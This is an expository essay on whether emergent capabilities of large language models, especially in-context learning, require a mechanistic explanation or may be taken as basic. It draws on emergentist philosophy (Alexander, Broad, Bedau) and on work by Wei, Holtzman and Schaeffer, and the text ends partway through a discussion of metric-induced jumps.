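# Whether emergent capabilities of AI models need a mechanistic explanation or may be accepted as basic

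## What it means to take a model capability as basic

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Suppose someone gives such a model the following lines and lets it continue:

```
lamp → amplu
stone → tonesu
bridge → ridgebu
garden →
```

A capable model will write "ardengu". The rule behind the pairs (move the first letter to the end, then add a "u") isn't in the prompt, and nobody adjusted the model to follow it. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model performs a new task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set by training). A prompt with a few worked examples, like this one, is called few-shot, and one with only an instruction is called zero-shot.

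It is surprising that a model can work out a rule from three cases, because training rewards it only for predicting what comes next in ordinary text, and no programmer wrote a procedure for the task. Something in the trained network nevertheless does the job of such a procedure. The question is whether scientists may accept a capability like this as basic, describing and using it until someone offers a mechanism, or whether it needs an explanation from the start.

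### How a model arrives at the next word

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made in-context learning famous with OpenAI's GPT-3, which uses a design called a transformer. GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers and passes these lists through 96 layers. Each layer has 96 attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, followed by a step that updates the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program uses those probabilities to pick the next token.

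All of these steps use the network's weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. GPT-3's training covered 300 billion tokens. People can phrase almost any task as text to continue, so they can use a next-word predictor for almost any task. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a translation request that reads "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is ...".

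Write θ for the weights and c for the text so far. The model computes

p(next token | c; θ).

In-context learning changes only the context c, not the parameters θ that training changes. The three word pairs can therefore affect the answer only through the intermediate numbers that the network computes for this prompt. Only the attention heads can carry information from the lines about lamps and bridges to the position after "garden →", so people looking for a mechanism have studied those heads closely, especially one type called the induction head.

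### From GPT-3 to "emergent abilities"

Researchers had given language models tasks as text before 2020, when Brown and colleagues named the practice and tested it systematically on eight models with 125 million to 175 billion weights. They made some tasks artificial so that the training text was unlikely to contain them. In one group of tasks, the model received 100 solved examples and then had to restore an altered word. GPT-3 restored 66.9% of words with random punctuation or spaces between the letters, 38.6% of words with rotated letters, 40.2% of the easier anagrams and 15.1% of the harder ones. It could not restore reversed words. With a single example, the scores fell by half or more, and with only an instruction, the model could rarely do any of the tasks.

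Those scores come from a 2020 model, and they matter here for the gap between no examples and a hundred. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the examples must have made the difference, but it is less clear how. Brown and colleagues could not say whether GPT-3 learns such a task from scratch when it reads the prompt or recognises one that it met in training, and they thought the answer might vary from task to task. The "ardengu" prompt is ambiguous in the same way, because its rule is closely related to Pig Latin, the children's word game, and a sceptic can say that the model has merely recognised an old game with a new ending. De Wynter (2025) adds in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that a model may solve a task by deduction, which does not always imply learning. The two readings need different explanations. If the model recognises tasks, we need to explain how it stores them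 and picks the right one, but if it learns them, something in the network must work like a learning algorithm.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "emergent" for abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. Wei and colleagues add that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models, and that performance stays near chance until some threshold of scale, then rises well above it. The standard example is three-digit addition. According to figures repeated in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), a model with six billion weights gets 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%.

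In-context learning and emergent abilities overlap but are not the same. Most of the examples that Wei and colleagues first present are tasks that a model performs from a few-shot prompt, so the model shows these abilities through in-context learning. But Brown and colleagues found that few-shot performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with model size, so a general ability to use examples can grow steadily while success at a particular task jumps.

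Other writers use "emergent" for other things. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, count four usages in the literature:

- a property for which nobody explicitly trained the model (one much-cited report describes few-shot learning in GPT-3 as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise");
- a property that the model learned from its training data, which is close to the opposite;
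- a property that larger models have and smaller ones lack, as in Wei and colleagues;
- a property that appears suddenly and at an unforeseeable scale.

Critics object to all the proposed definitions of an emergent capability. To show that a capability did not come from the training data, someone would have to show that the data held no basis for it, and there is no accepted method for doing that. Calling a capability "learned from the data" just describes successful training. A difference between small and large models may only reflect the larger model's greater capacity to learn what the data contained. Suddenness is hard to establish because developers release too few sizes of model for anyone to know whether performance rises steeply between them, and some critics also claim that the jumps are an artefact of how researchers score the answers. Despite these objections, *Agentic Large Language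 Models* (2026) still gives the definition by Wei and colleagues, with the caveat that the suddenness is contested.

Krakauer and colleagues reject most of this usage. They argue that in physics and biology, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a new, shorter description predicts its behaviour without reference to the underlying details. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water using bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without reference to molecules. By this definition, neither a sudden jump nor an absence of explicit training is evidence of emergence. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt this stricter standard in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, and observe that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested against it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition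 in its explainer, which treats every ability of a neural network as emergent because people design only the architecture and the training algorithm.

Each usage picks out a different thing to explain. One is why addition appears somewhere between 13 and 175 billion weights, and the other is how the larger model adds. Someone could explain either without being able to explain the other. Anyone who calls an emergent ability "basic" should therefore first say whether they mean the threshold or the ability.

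### Three claims in one word

"Basic" has its own ambiguity, and an argument for one of its meanings often does nothing for the others.

Someone who calls in-context learning basic may mean that it is a brute fact, one with no explanation in terms of anything more fundamental. This is a claim about the world, so its truth doesn't depend on what researchers currently know. A single good explanation would refute it.

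Calling the capability provisionally basic is a much weaker claim. It means that present theory leaves the capability unexplained and builds on it, without claiming that no explanation exists. Brown and colleagues treat in-context learning this way and show no sign of thinking it is brute. For most of their paper, they take it as given, measuring how accuracy changes with the number of examples and the size of the model without explaining what happens inside. Then, among the limitations, they call "understanding precisely how few-shot learning works" an important unexplored direction. They would be unlikely to recommend this if they thought there was nothing to find. Treating the capability as provisionally basic is still respectable. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, teaches readers how to write few-shot prompts and leaves why they work as an interesting question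 to explore.

A capability can also be basic relative to a theory that uses it to explain other things but does not explain it. In-context learning has this role in one deflationary account of emergent abilities. Rogers and Luccioni cite work by Lu and colleagues on 18 models that attributes most of the supposed emergent abilities to in-context learning. Krakauer and colleagues summarise a similar argument: larger models get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt, and this one improvement looks like many separate new abilities. In-context learning could keep this role even if its mechanism were fully known, just as engineers still use classical mechanics to build bridges although physics has a deeper theory. Being basic in this sense therefore differs from being a brute fact, because another theory may fully explain the capability.

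The fact that nobody can currently explain how a model does something is little evidence that no explanation exists. People developing a theory of prompting can reasonably leave that question to other researchers, but it doesn't follow that nobody needs an answer.

### The arithmetic is known

Every position has to accept that anyone who has a model's weights can calculate its output probabilities with known arithmetic. GPT-3 performs very roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so computing the probabilities for the token after "garden →" takes some 350 billion operations. The model's next token may then be drawn at random according to those probabilities. A printout of every step would prove that the model had to favour the answer it favoured, but a reader would find the capability as puzzling as before.

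Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that researchers have a complete description of networks that classify images or play Go, in the form of their weights and operations, but that nobody the two knew felt they grasped how the networks work. Similarly, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate a language model's internal operations precisely, as nobody can with a brain, but that the field has little agreement on an overarching framework.

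A defender of brute facts must be making a claim about the general fact that networks with this sort of training come to learn from their prompts. She may hold, for instance, that no account of this fact is more fundamental or more illuminating than the fact itself. She can't mean that nobody could derive a network's output from its parts, even in principle, because the arithmetic is known. Philosophers have a notion of emergence that strong, but CSET dismisses it for deep learning in a footnote and, in its main text, describes unexpected abilities as "neither magical nor inexplicable".

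People still dispute whether a shorter, intelligible account of a capability exists and whether anyone is obliged to provide one. These are separate questions, because such an account could exist without anyone having a duty to look for it, or could be urgently needed but not exist.

Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go to consider whether a compact explanation of a trained network exists. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody knows of a similar set of rules for Go, where every short list leaves out a lot that would improve play. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that broadly capable networks are like Go, because most of what such a network holds comes from a world full of particulars that do not compress. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. Lillicrap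 and Kording also allow that someone may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, or prove that there can be none.

The suspicion concerns whole networks, but a single capability may be different. Facts about balloons are many and unconnected, while the rule that turns "garden" into "ardengu" can be stated in one line. A general ability to learn such rules could have a compact description even if the network as a whole has none. Whether it does is a question for experiment, even though it is impossible to summarise everything a model has absorbed.

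### Describing, predicting and explaining

Much disagreement about what is owed comes from running together three achievements.

A description states what happens and under which conditions. Brown and colleagues' plots of accuracy against the number of examples are descriptions. So are scaling laws, which relate a model's error at next-token prediction to its size and the computation used to train it.

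A good description often lets us predict unexamined cases, but only for the quantity it describes. Scaling laws for prediction error have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, but developers cannot use them to predict the size at which a model will start to add numbers. Wei and colleagues ran into this limit when they re-examined six of their emergent tasks with a finer measure, the probability the model gave to the right answer. This measure improved even among small models whose accuracy had not improved. They say the finding neither explains why accuracy jumps nor lets anyone predict where the jump will happen.

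An explanation gives the reason something happens, and so shows what would have been different under other conditions. Wei and colleagues sketch one for tasks that need several steps in sequence. If a problem takes *l* sequential steps, the network may need at least on the order of *l* layers to carry them out. This would explain why there is a threshold, but it doesn't predict any particular model's score, because depth alone does not guarantee that the network will learn the right steps.

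A description of what a model can do may remain correct even when the explanation proposed for it is weakened. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size on Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suggested that this might be because GPT-3 reads text in one direction only, and they proposed a large model that reads in both directions as a remedy. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, which also reads in one direction, later scored above chance with 540 billion weights. This greatly weakened the proposed explanation, but the description of GPT-3 remained correct. Extending GPT-3's flat curve without any explanation would also have given the wrong prediction for PaLM.

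It is possible, then, to have a description without a prediction, or a prediction without an explanation, and people who ask whether a capability "needs explaining" often differ over which of these would satisfy them. Four positions result:

- Some emergent capabilities are brute facts, and a finished science of language models would list them among its starting points.
- Researchers should first establish exactly what a capability is and which regularities it obeys, and until they have done so they may treat it as provisionally basic.
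- A capability remains unexplained, however well anyone can measure or predict it, until someone identifies the parts and operations inside the model that produce it.
- An explanation is owed but need not describe any internal parts, as when Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, account for in-context learning by the model's inferring a hidden concept that the examples in the prompt share.

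## The view that emergent capabilities are brute facts

Calling in-context learning a brute fact, though it can sound like giving up, is the same kind of claim that philosophers defended with some care about chemistry, life and mind a century ago. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Vladimír Havlík (2025) applies much of their reasoning to language models.

### Natural piety

In *The Order of Qualities*, Samuel Alexander (1920) describes the world as a series of levels: motion, matter, qualities such as colour, then life, then mind. When processes at one level form a complex enough arrangement, the arrangement has a quality that its ingredients lack. Some arrangements of chemical processes, for instance, are alive. Alexander holds that nobody can explain why such an arrangement has its new quality. He says we have to note it "under the compulsion of brute empirical fact" or, as he prefers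 to say, accept it with "natural piety", a phrase from Wordsworth.

Alexander held that life can be expressed "without residue" in physical and chemical terms, provided one knows the arrangement. He saw no need for the "entelechy", a directing agent that the biologist Hans Driesch had proposed to explain how damaged embryos can still develop normally. His claim about the limits of explanation was narrower. He thought that someone who knew the state of the universe at one instant, and the law by which it changes, could work out the position of everything at any later time, but could not say what qualities the resulting arrangements would have without living to observe them.

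C. D. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, defines the idea more precisely. Suppose that parts A, B and C in an arrangement R make up a whole, R(A, B, C), and that all wholes of this form share a characteristic property. The property is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the arrangement and of how A, B and C behave alone or in other kinds of whole. Broad's example was silver chloride. As far as anyone then knew, a chemist could learn its properties only by examining a sample, however much they knew about silver, chlorine and all their other compounds. (Physicists have since explained much of the chemistry he had in mind, but the definition doesn't depend on the example.) A clock's behaviour, by contrast, is not emergent, because someone who has never seen a clock could predict what it will do from a plan of its parts and knowledge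 of how springs and rigid bodies behave.

On this account the parts still completely determine the emergent property. Silver and chlorine combined in the right way always produce something with the properties of silver chloride, but this connection doesn't follow from any more general law. Broad calls such a connection a trans-ordinal law. He sees nothing unscientific in it, because once people have discovered the law they can use it to make predictions, design experiments and control things. He points out that chemists had made great progress long before anyone had an electron theory to explain their results.

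Broad also distinguishes emergence from mathematical difficulty. He imagines a "mathematical archangel" who can see the structure of atoms and for whom no calculation is too long. Even the archangel would have to observe a sample to know its emergent properties, so a property that is merely too hard for us to calculate isn't emergent. Broad treats our mathematical difficulties as a "trivial qualification".

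John Symons (2018), in *Brute Facts about Emergence*, argues that if a property is really new, whatever came before can't fully explain it, so some fact about it must be brute relative to what came before. Anyone who believes in emergent properties therefore has to reject the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that every fact has an explanation. Critics saw this as hostility to science, and in 1952 Arthur Pap called it "metaphysical obscurantism". Symons thinks emergentists can accept this consequence. Most metaphysicians already reject the strong form of the principle, he says, because of Peter van Inwagen's argument that if every truth had a sufficient reason, no truth could have been otherwise. The part of the principle that people rely on survives as a working rule that we should be sceptical when someone says a thing has no explanation. If we hear that an aeroplane's disappearance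 is unexplained, for example, we assume that nobody has found the cause yet, and we would need a lot of persuading that there was none.

That rule allows that brute facts may exist, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have found one.

### From chemistry to neural networks

An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first mathematical model of a network of such units in 1943. Each unit is well understood, but engineers can't tell from the units what abilities a bigger network will have. Havlík calls this "creation without understanding" and attributes it to emergence. He writes that emergent phenomena have the status of "brute empirical facts". The phrase comes from Alexander, and the rest of Havlík's sentence, about higher qualities that form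 a new order of existence with its own laws, also follows Alexander nearly word for word.

Havlík bases his case for applying it to networks on their nonlinearity. If each layer computed only weighted sums, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, and the network could not learn complicated patterns. So the layers also apply nonlinear functions to the signals, and such systems can be very sensitive to their starting conditions. Havlík cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ before training could have the same effect as replacing all the initial weights with new random ones. He compares this with the weather, which follows known equations but cannot be forecast far ahead. He adds that an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the network as a whole, since no single neuron or layer has it.

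He concludes from this that no analytical method can derive a model's abilities from its neurons, or its neurons from its abilities. He suggests that the two levels are "symmetrically irreducible". He thinks the same is true of a model's training data and what the model learns, in that nobody can infer either from the other.

Abilities may have an explanation even though nobody can infer the neurons from them. Similarly, you can know that a device tells the time without knowing whether it contains a pendulum or a quartz crystal, and nobody concludes from this that clocks can't be explained.

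Whether anyone can infer the abilities from the neurons depends on what "analytical" means. Havlík may well be right if it means a formula that gives the abilities without going through the computation. But if any derivation counts, he is wrong, because the arithmetic is known. Broad's archangel could compute the probability of every possible next token for the "garden →" prompt, and for every other prompt, without ever having seen a language model run. The neurons follow the same arithmetic in this network as in any other, and the rule for combining them (each layer works on the previous layer's output) is equally general. By Broad's test, a language model's abilities are therefore not emergent, because they can be deduced from its parts and their arrangement, as a clock's behavior can. Broad's safest examples of emergence were sensations. The archangel could predict everything that ammonia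 does to the lining of the nose, but not what it smells like. Writing "ardengu", by contrast, consists in giving high probability to the right tokens, and the archangel can calculate those probabilities.

Havlík doesn't distinguish impossibility in practice from impossibility in principle. He says it is "practically impossible" to predict when a network will acquire an ability, but elsewhere that nobody can deduce its generalisation from its neurons "in principle and even more so in practice". His reasons, complexity and sensitivity to small changes, support only the practical claim, and Broad set aside that sort of difficulty as trivial.

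Havlík also appeals to physics. Kaplan and colleagues, who measured the scaling laws of language models, compared them to the ideal gas law and hoped that someone would find a deeper theory underlying them, as statistical mechanics underlies thermodynamics. Havlík answers that philosophers and physicists still dispute whether thermodynamics really follows from statistical mechanics, because some quantities in the derivation have to come from experiment. Even if they do, an incomplete derivation doesn't make the gas law a brute fact. A theory of gases as moving molecules can use a few measured values and still explain why heating a sealed container raises the pressure.

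### Having to run the system

A weaker notion of emergence suits networks better, and Havlík uses it too. Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) describes "an innocent form of emergence" that he finds in several sciences, including connectionist modelling, the study of neural networks. His definition, as Symons quotes it, counts a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if and only if someone can derive it from the rules for the small parts and the external conditions, "but only by simulation". The standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each tick depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. The rules fit in two lines, but for many starting patterns the only known way to find out what the grid will look like after a thousand ticks is to run it that long. In Bedau's view, even a calculator of unlimited power would have to run the simulation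 to derive a weakly emergent state.

Havlík hypothesizes that the abilities of networks are like this. By simulation he means actually producing the abilities, so his claim is that the only way to find out what training will produce is to train the network. This is plausible, because each adjustment during training starts from the weights that earlier adjustments left, and nobody has a formula that gives the final weights directly. The claim is weaker for a trained model completing a single prompt, because the model computes the next token in one pass through its layers.

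Symons counts the absence of a shortcut as a scientifically respectable brute fact. He says that a single calculation gives Jupiter's position on a future date, whereas finding a particle's position in a simulated fluid takes a long series of steps that nobody can shorten. If no shortcut exists, that is a fact about the mathematics, not a result of anyone's ignorance, and nothing beyond the series of steps explains why the property appears. Such a fact is hard to establish, however. Symons's example relies on what mathematicians currently know about the equations for fluids, and the lack of a known solution does not prove that there can be none.

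Even with a proof, "brute" would now mean much less than it did for Alexander, because the steps lead from the beginning of the run to its end without a gap and only a quicker route is missing. A system may also have no quicker route in general but still have one for particular patterns. In the Game of Life, a five-cell shape called the glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four ticks. Anyone who has checked those four ticks can say where an undisturbed glider will be after four hundred, and why it moves, without following the individual cells. In-context learning could be like a glider or like a randomly filled grid, and we can't tell which from the network's complexity alone.

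In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Nora Berenstain proposes a stricter definition that would make weak emergence even less of an obstacle to explanation. She argues that the large-scale states must be algorithmically compressible as well as require simulation, meaning that a short description can specify them in place of a full list. Without some such condition, meaningless static could count as emergent as long as there was no shortcut to it. If she is right, every weakly emergent ability has a compact description at the level of the whole system, which gives people trying to explain the ability something definite to look for.

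Researchers who have to run a model to learn what it does can also experiment on it. They can have the model complete the word pairs, disable one attention head, and have it try again. The whole experiment is simulation, yet it can show which parts of the model the answer depended on.

### Grokking and the size of the parts

Havlík's most direct argument against mechanistic explanation concerns grokking, a sudden and late change from memorising to generalising. Power and colleagues at OpenAI, whom he quotes, gave it this name in 2022. A network gets its training examples right but does no better than chance on new examples, which normally means that it has only memorised. If training continues, accuracy on the new examples sometimes climbs towards perfection long afterwards. Because the change comes from further training and not from a larger network, Havlík takes grokking as evidence that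 emergence isn't just an effect of scale.

He also discusses a study by Li and colleagues (2025), who report grokking during the training of a large language model. They followed the pathways that training examples take through the network and found that these were random at first but became more structured later, with different examples sharing more of them. They offer this as a mechanistic explanation that demystifies how generalisation emerges.

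Havlík replies that this is "not a satisfactory goal". He says that emergence was never mystical and so doesn't need demystifying. He also says that researchers can't deduce the network's generalisation from a description of each neuron's activity, however detailed.

Li and colleagues explain generalisation by pathways through the network. Their explanation could be correct even if Havlík is right about the neurons and nobody ever finds out what a particular one contributes, just as a mechanic can explain a gearbox without tracking its atoms. An argument against explaining a network by its neurons leaves open explanations by attention heads, groups of heads or patterns of activity across a layer, as well as accounts that average over the details. A better reason for caution about the pathways is that the finding, as Havlík reports it, is a correlation between shared pathways and generalisation.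 Shared pathways may produce generalisation, but they could also result from it.

Havlík allows that if grokking occurs across many domains and develops similarly in each, it is a regularity, or perhaps a law, that depends on the structure of the network and the learning process. This is close to Broad's trans-ordinal law, which people can study by varying the parts and the structure one at a time. Such a law would be brute only if it followed from nothing more general, and his only reason for thinking it meets that condition is again the complexity of networks.

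He still thinks description alone is not enough. He opens his paper by saying that the existence of these abilities "necessitates an explanation", and he finds Wei and colleagues' definition by model size "too phenomenological" because it records how the curves look but not what happens inside the model. If developers had only ever built large models, nobody could have defined emergence by comparing sizes, but the abilities would still have arisen and had causes. He thinks other definitions, such as those based on suddenness or the lack of explicit training, also pick out features that accompany emergence. He wants to define it instead by the "inner dynamic transformation of information" in the network. It's hard to see how anyone could do that without finding out which information goes where, which Li and colleagues seem to be doing.

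### Whether in-context learning explains the other abilities

Havlík also rejects the proposal by Lu and colleagues that most supposedly emergent abilities are really the result of in-context learning. He objects that what a model does can't be attributed to the prompt as if the prompt were separate from the model. Without any input, a trained network is only a store of numbers. Once there is an input, he argues, it appears at the level of neurons as a pattern of "on" and "off" states, and nothing in the pattern marks some states as examples and others as the task. The network as a whole produces what follows.

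He is right that the ability to use examples belongs to the model. Tracing the other abilities back to it still leaves that one unexplained, and saying that the others were never "truly" emergent doesn't explain it.

However, the argument about neurons would also rule out saying that a question influenced an answer, since at that level the question too is only a pattern of states. Researchers can also find out what the examples do without identifying them among the neurons. Brown and colleagues left them out, and GPT-3 could then rarely restore the altered words. The argument also fits badly with Havlík's own position that the higher level has regularities of its own that nobody can see in the neurons. The difference between an example and a task could be one of them.

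### Gaps in explanation and gaps in reality

John Heil, in *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, objects to the whole approach. He argues that when people say life emerged from non-living ingredients, or particles emerged from the radiation left by the Big Bang, they use the word to cover up their ignorance and mistake gaps in explanation for gaps in reality. He adds that philosophers don't agree on what they are arguing about. Rival theories of causation can at least start from uncontroversial cases of one thing causing another, whereas rival theories of emergence seem to describe entirely different phenomena. He would rather people worked out in detail how simple parts give rise to complex wholes.

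Some talk about language models deserves the criticism that calling an ability emergent doesn't explain it. "Addition emerged at 175 billion weights" gives the approximate size at which the ability appeared, but doesn't explain why the model can add. The criticism also applies to Havlík where he infers that abilities are brute from the difficulty of predicting them.

Emergentists can answer Heil with arguments from Broad and Symons. They don't have to use the word "emergent" as an explanation, since Alexander used it to mark a place where explanation stops. Whether explanation does stop in a given case is a matter for evidence. Broad admitted that, except in the case of sensations, a law that looks emergent may always turn out to reflect our poor knowledge of small-scale structure or our poor mathematics. Symons likewise grants that lacking an explanation is different from knowing that there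 is none. But people do sometimes know that no explanation of a certain kind exists. John Bell proved that no theory in which particles influence one another only locally can account for certain predictions of quantum mechanics, and experiments agree with the predictions. Someone who says that these predictions have no local explanation is reporting a discovery, so Heil can't dismiss every claim that no explanation exists as a confusion.

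Symons also argues that we could never know that a theory lists all the fundamental facts. For example, the inhabitants of a universe that expands and collapses over and over might predict everything in the cycle, but their theory could still omit a one-off event that started it. A language model is loosely similar. A complete theory of the finished network could start from its weights and leave out the training that produced them, and the weights would look like bare facts to someone who had only that theory. But developers can also study the training, which explains the weights even though they are basic relative to a theory of the running model.

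Proofs like Bell's are rare, as Symons says, and they need exact definitions. Havlík offers only an analogy between language models and other complex systems, not a proof. To show that in-context learning is brute, someone would have to define it precisely and then rule out whole classes of explanation, including those that use parts larger than neurons. Until then, we should doubt the claim that it has no explanation, as we would doubt the same claim about the aeroplane.

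## The view that careful description comes first

Someone can believe that in-context learning has a mechanism and still think it is too early to look for one. Nobody has worked out exactly what language models do, so researchers who look for the responsible parts could easily explain the wrong thing. People who take this view treat the capability as basic for now.

### Cataloguing what models do

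Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, use a thought experiment to argue that careful description should come first. A company releases a new kind of model, the Newformer, which beats transformers on most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). It has no attention heads. Training it cost so much that nobody can afford to repeat it, and smaller versions don't show the same interesting behaviour. Researchers who had studied transformers through their attention heads would have to start again. Those who had catalogued transformers' behaviour could immediately ask useful questions, such as whether the Newformer needs fewer examples in its prompt than a transformer does, or whether it too repeats phrases more often than its training text does.

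A milder version of this has already happened. Before transformers, many language models were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep updating a running summary of it. Researchers learned to visualise the gates that control this summary, but transformers have no such gates. Holtzman and colleagues point out that there is still no good theory of how the recurrent models worked, although the field has moved on from them.

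They define a behaviour as a rule that predicts some feature of a model's output from its input. Write X for the prompt, R for the randomness in choosing tokens, and M(X, R) for the text that the model produces. A behaviour B looks only at the prompt and returns a prediction, for instance that the model will get stuck repeating itself. The information it gives about the output is

I(M(X, R); B(X)) = H(M(X, R)) − H(M(X, R) | B(X)),

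where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is our uncertainty about the output before we apply the rule, and the second is what remains afterwards, both averaged over some range of prompts. If the prompts are lists of word pairs like "lamp → amplu", a rule that returns the word the pattern requires removes most of our uncertainty about what a capable model will write.

By this measure alone, the best rule for a model that always picks the likeliest token would be a complete copy of the model, which predicts everything and clarifies nothing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore add a penalty for length and look for the behaviour that minimises

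|C(B)| + α H(M(X, R) | B(X)).

Here |C(B)| is the number of bits needed to write the rule down, and α sets how much accuracy matters relative to brevity. By this standard, a one-line rule that holds for many prompts does much better than a printout of 175 billion weights.

A benchmark score doesn't identify a behaviour in this sense. SNLI, for example, is meant to test whether a system can judge if one sentence follows from another, but researchers found that systems could do well on it after reading only the second sentence. Anyone who had looked inside such a system for the mechanism of logical inference would not have found one, because it didn't have one.

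Findings about a model's internals can also mislead researchers who can't connect them to behaviour. Several groups noticed that the vectors (lists of numbers) inside large language models tend to point in similar directions, and tried to correct this as a defect. Later work suggests that the similarity may be harmless or even helpful. Some abilities are also poorly understood in people as well as in models. Holtzman and colleagues remark that we can't explain how ChatGPT writes a short story partly because we can't explain how anyone writes one.

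Proponents of this view are open to mechanistic explanations, but they want researchers to ask what models do before asking how and why. They expect a catalogue of model behaviors to guide the search for mechanisms.

### Experiments on the prompt

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend prompting, the main tool for this work. They distinguish prompt engineering, the search for the wording that gets the best result, from prompt science, in which a researcher varies the prompt to test a claim about the model. One such claim, which an experiment could show to be false, is that adding "let's think step by step" raises scores on mathematics problems.

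Holtzman and Tan see mechanistic interpretability, the search for the internal parts and computations that cause a model's behaviour, as a complement to prompting. In prompting, researchers change the input and observe the effect on the output, while in interpretability they change the network itself. Holtzman and Tan compare the two methods using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical realisation of that procedure. They think prompting is best for finding out what a model computes and why, interpretability is best for finding out how the network realises a procedure, and either can help to identify the procedure itself. Prompting also works on a model of any size, whereas interpretability researchers need precise hypotheses about a network's parts and have mostly studied simple behaviour.

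The shift cipher shows how much someone can learn from prompts. In this cipher, each letter is replaced by the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues found that a language model could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did far worse with other shifts. A general procedure for counting along the alphabet would work about as well for 12 places as for 13, so the model probably lacked one and seems to have depended on familiar examples. Someone looking for the mechanism can now ask the better question of why success depends on the size of the shift.

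The same method could help with "ardengu". A researcher could replace the rule with one that is no harder to state but less like Pig Latin, such as moving the third letter to the front and adding a "k". A collapse in accuracy would support the suspicion that the model relies on its familiarity with Pig Latin, while similar accuracy would weaken it.

However, prompting a model can't always show how it reaches its answers. Holtzman and Tan themselves cite small transformers that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Nanda and colleagues found that one such network converts the numbers into rotations, and others later found that networks can learn more than one strategy for the task. If two networks give the same correct answers, the answers alone won't show which strategy each uses.

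Holtzman and Tan answer the complaint that prompting lacks mathematical theory by comparing it to plant breeding. Breeders had systematic ways of getting the crops they wanted long before anyone understood genes. The comparison supports treating a capability as basic only provisionally, since inheritance turned out to have a mechanism and breeders have made good use of it.

### Explanations that come too early

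Another reason for patience is that, historically, people without stable regularities to explain have seldom waited to find them. Instead, they have borrowed mechanisms from whatever was familiar. At different times, people have explained the brain as a hydraulic machine, a telegraph network and a computer. We can call an explanation a pseudo-mechanism if it has the form of a mechanism but no firm pattern in the data to support it.

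A pseudo-mechanism can do damage even after people abandon it. Eighteenth-century chemists held that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier's account, in which burning materials combine with oxygen, was much better. But the older chemists had used phlogiston to organise real observations, including the similarities among metals, which chemists now explain by freely moving electrons. When Lavoisier's followers rejected phlogiston, they also neglected some of these patterns. People can keep a pattern after rejecting its explanation if they record the two separately. Newton, Mendel and the founders of thermodynamics all made progress without specifying a mechanism.

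The same mistake is easy to make with language models. "The model studies the examples and works out the task" describes in-context learning by analogy with a student, and "the model looks up the task in its memory" describes it by analogy with a library or computer. Both sound like explanations, but they remain only analogies until someone works out what each predicts and tests it.

Even a poor guess at a mechanism can be useful, because it gives people a definite question in a field where they might otherwise not know where to begin. James Clerk Maxwell tried a series of mechanical analogies on his way to the theory of electromagnetism, while relying throughout on the patterns that Michael Faraday had found. The historical argument is therefore a reason not to believe early mechanisms too readily, but researchers can still propose them.

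### How a smooth gain can look like a jump

The best evidence for describing emergent abilities before explaining them is that better description has already changed what people need to explain. When Wei and colleagues plotted accuracy against model size, many curves stayed flat and then rose sharply, which naturally led people to ask what happens inside a model at that size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers, rather than from anything special happening in the model at that size.

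Suppose a task has a ten-token answer, and a model earns a point only if all ten tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

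Between the first model and the last, the chance of getting a token right nearly doubles, while the chance of a perfect answer rises about six-hundredfold. A graph of perfect answers would show one model that can't do the task, then one that mostly can't, then one that usually can. The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily over the same range.

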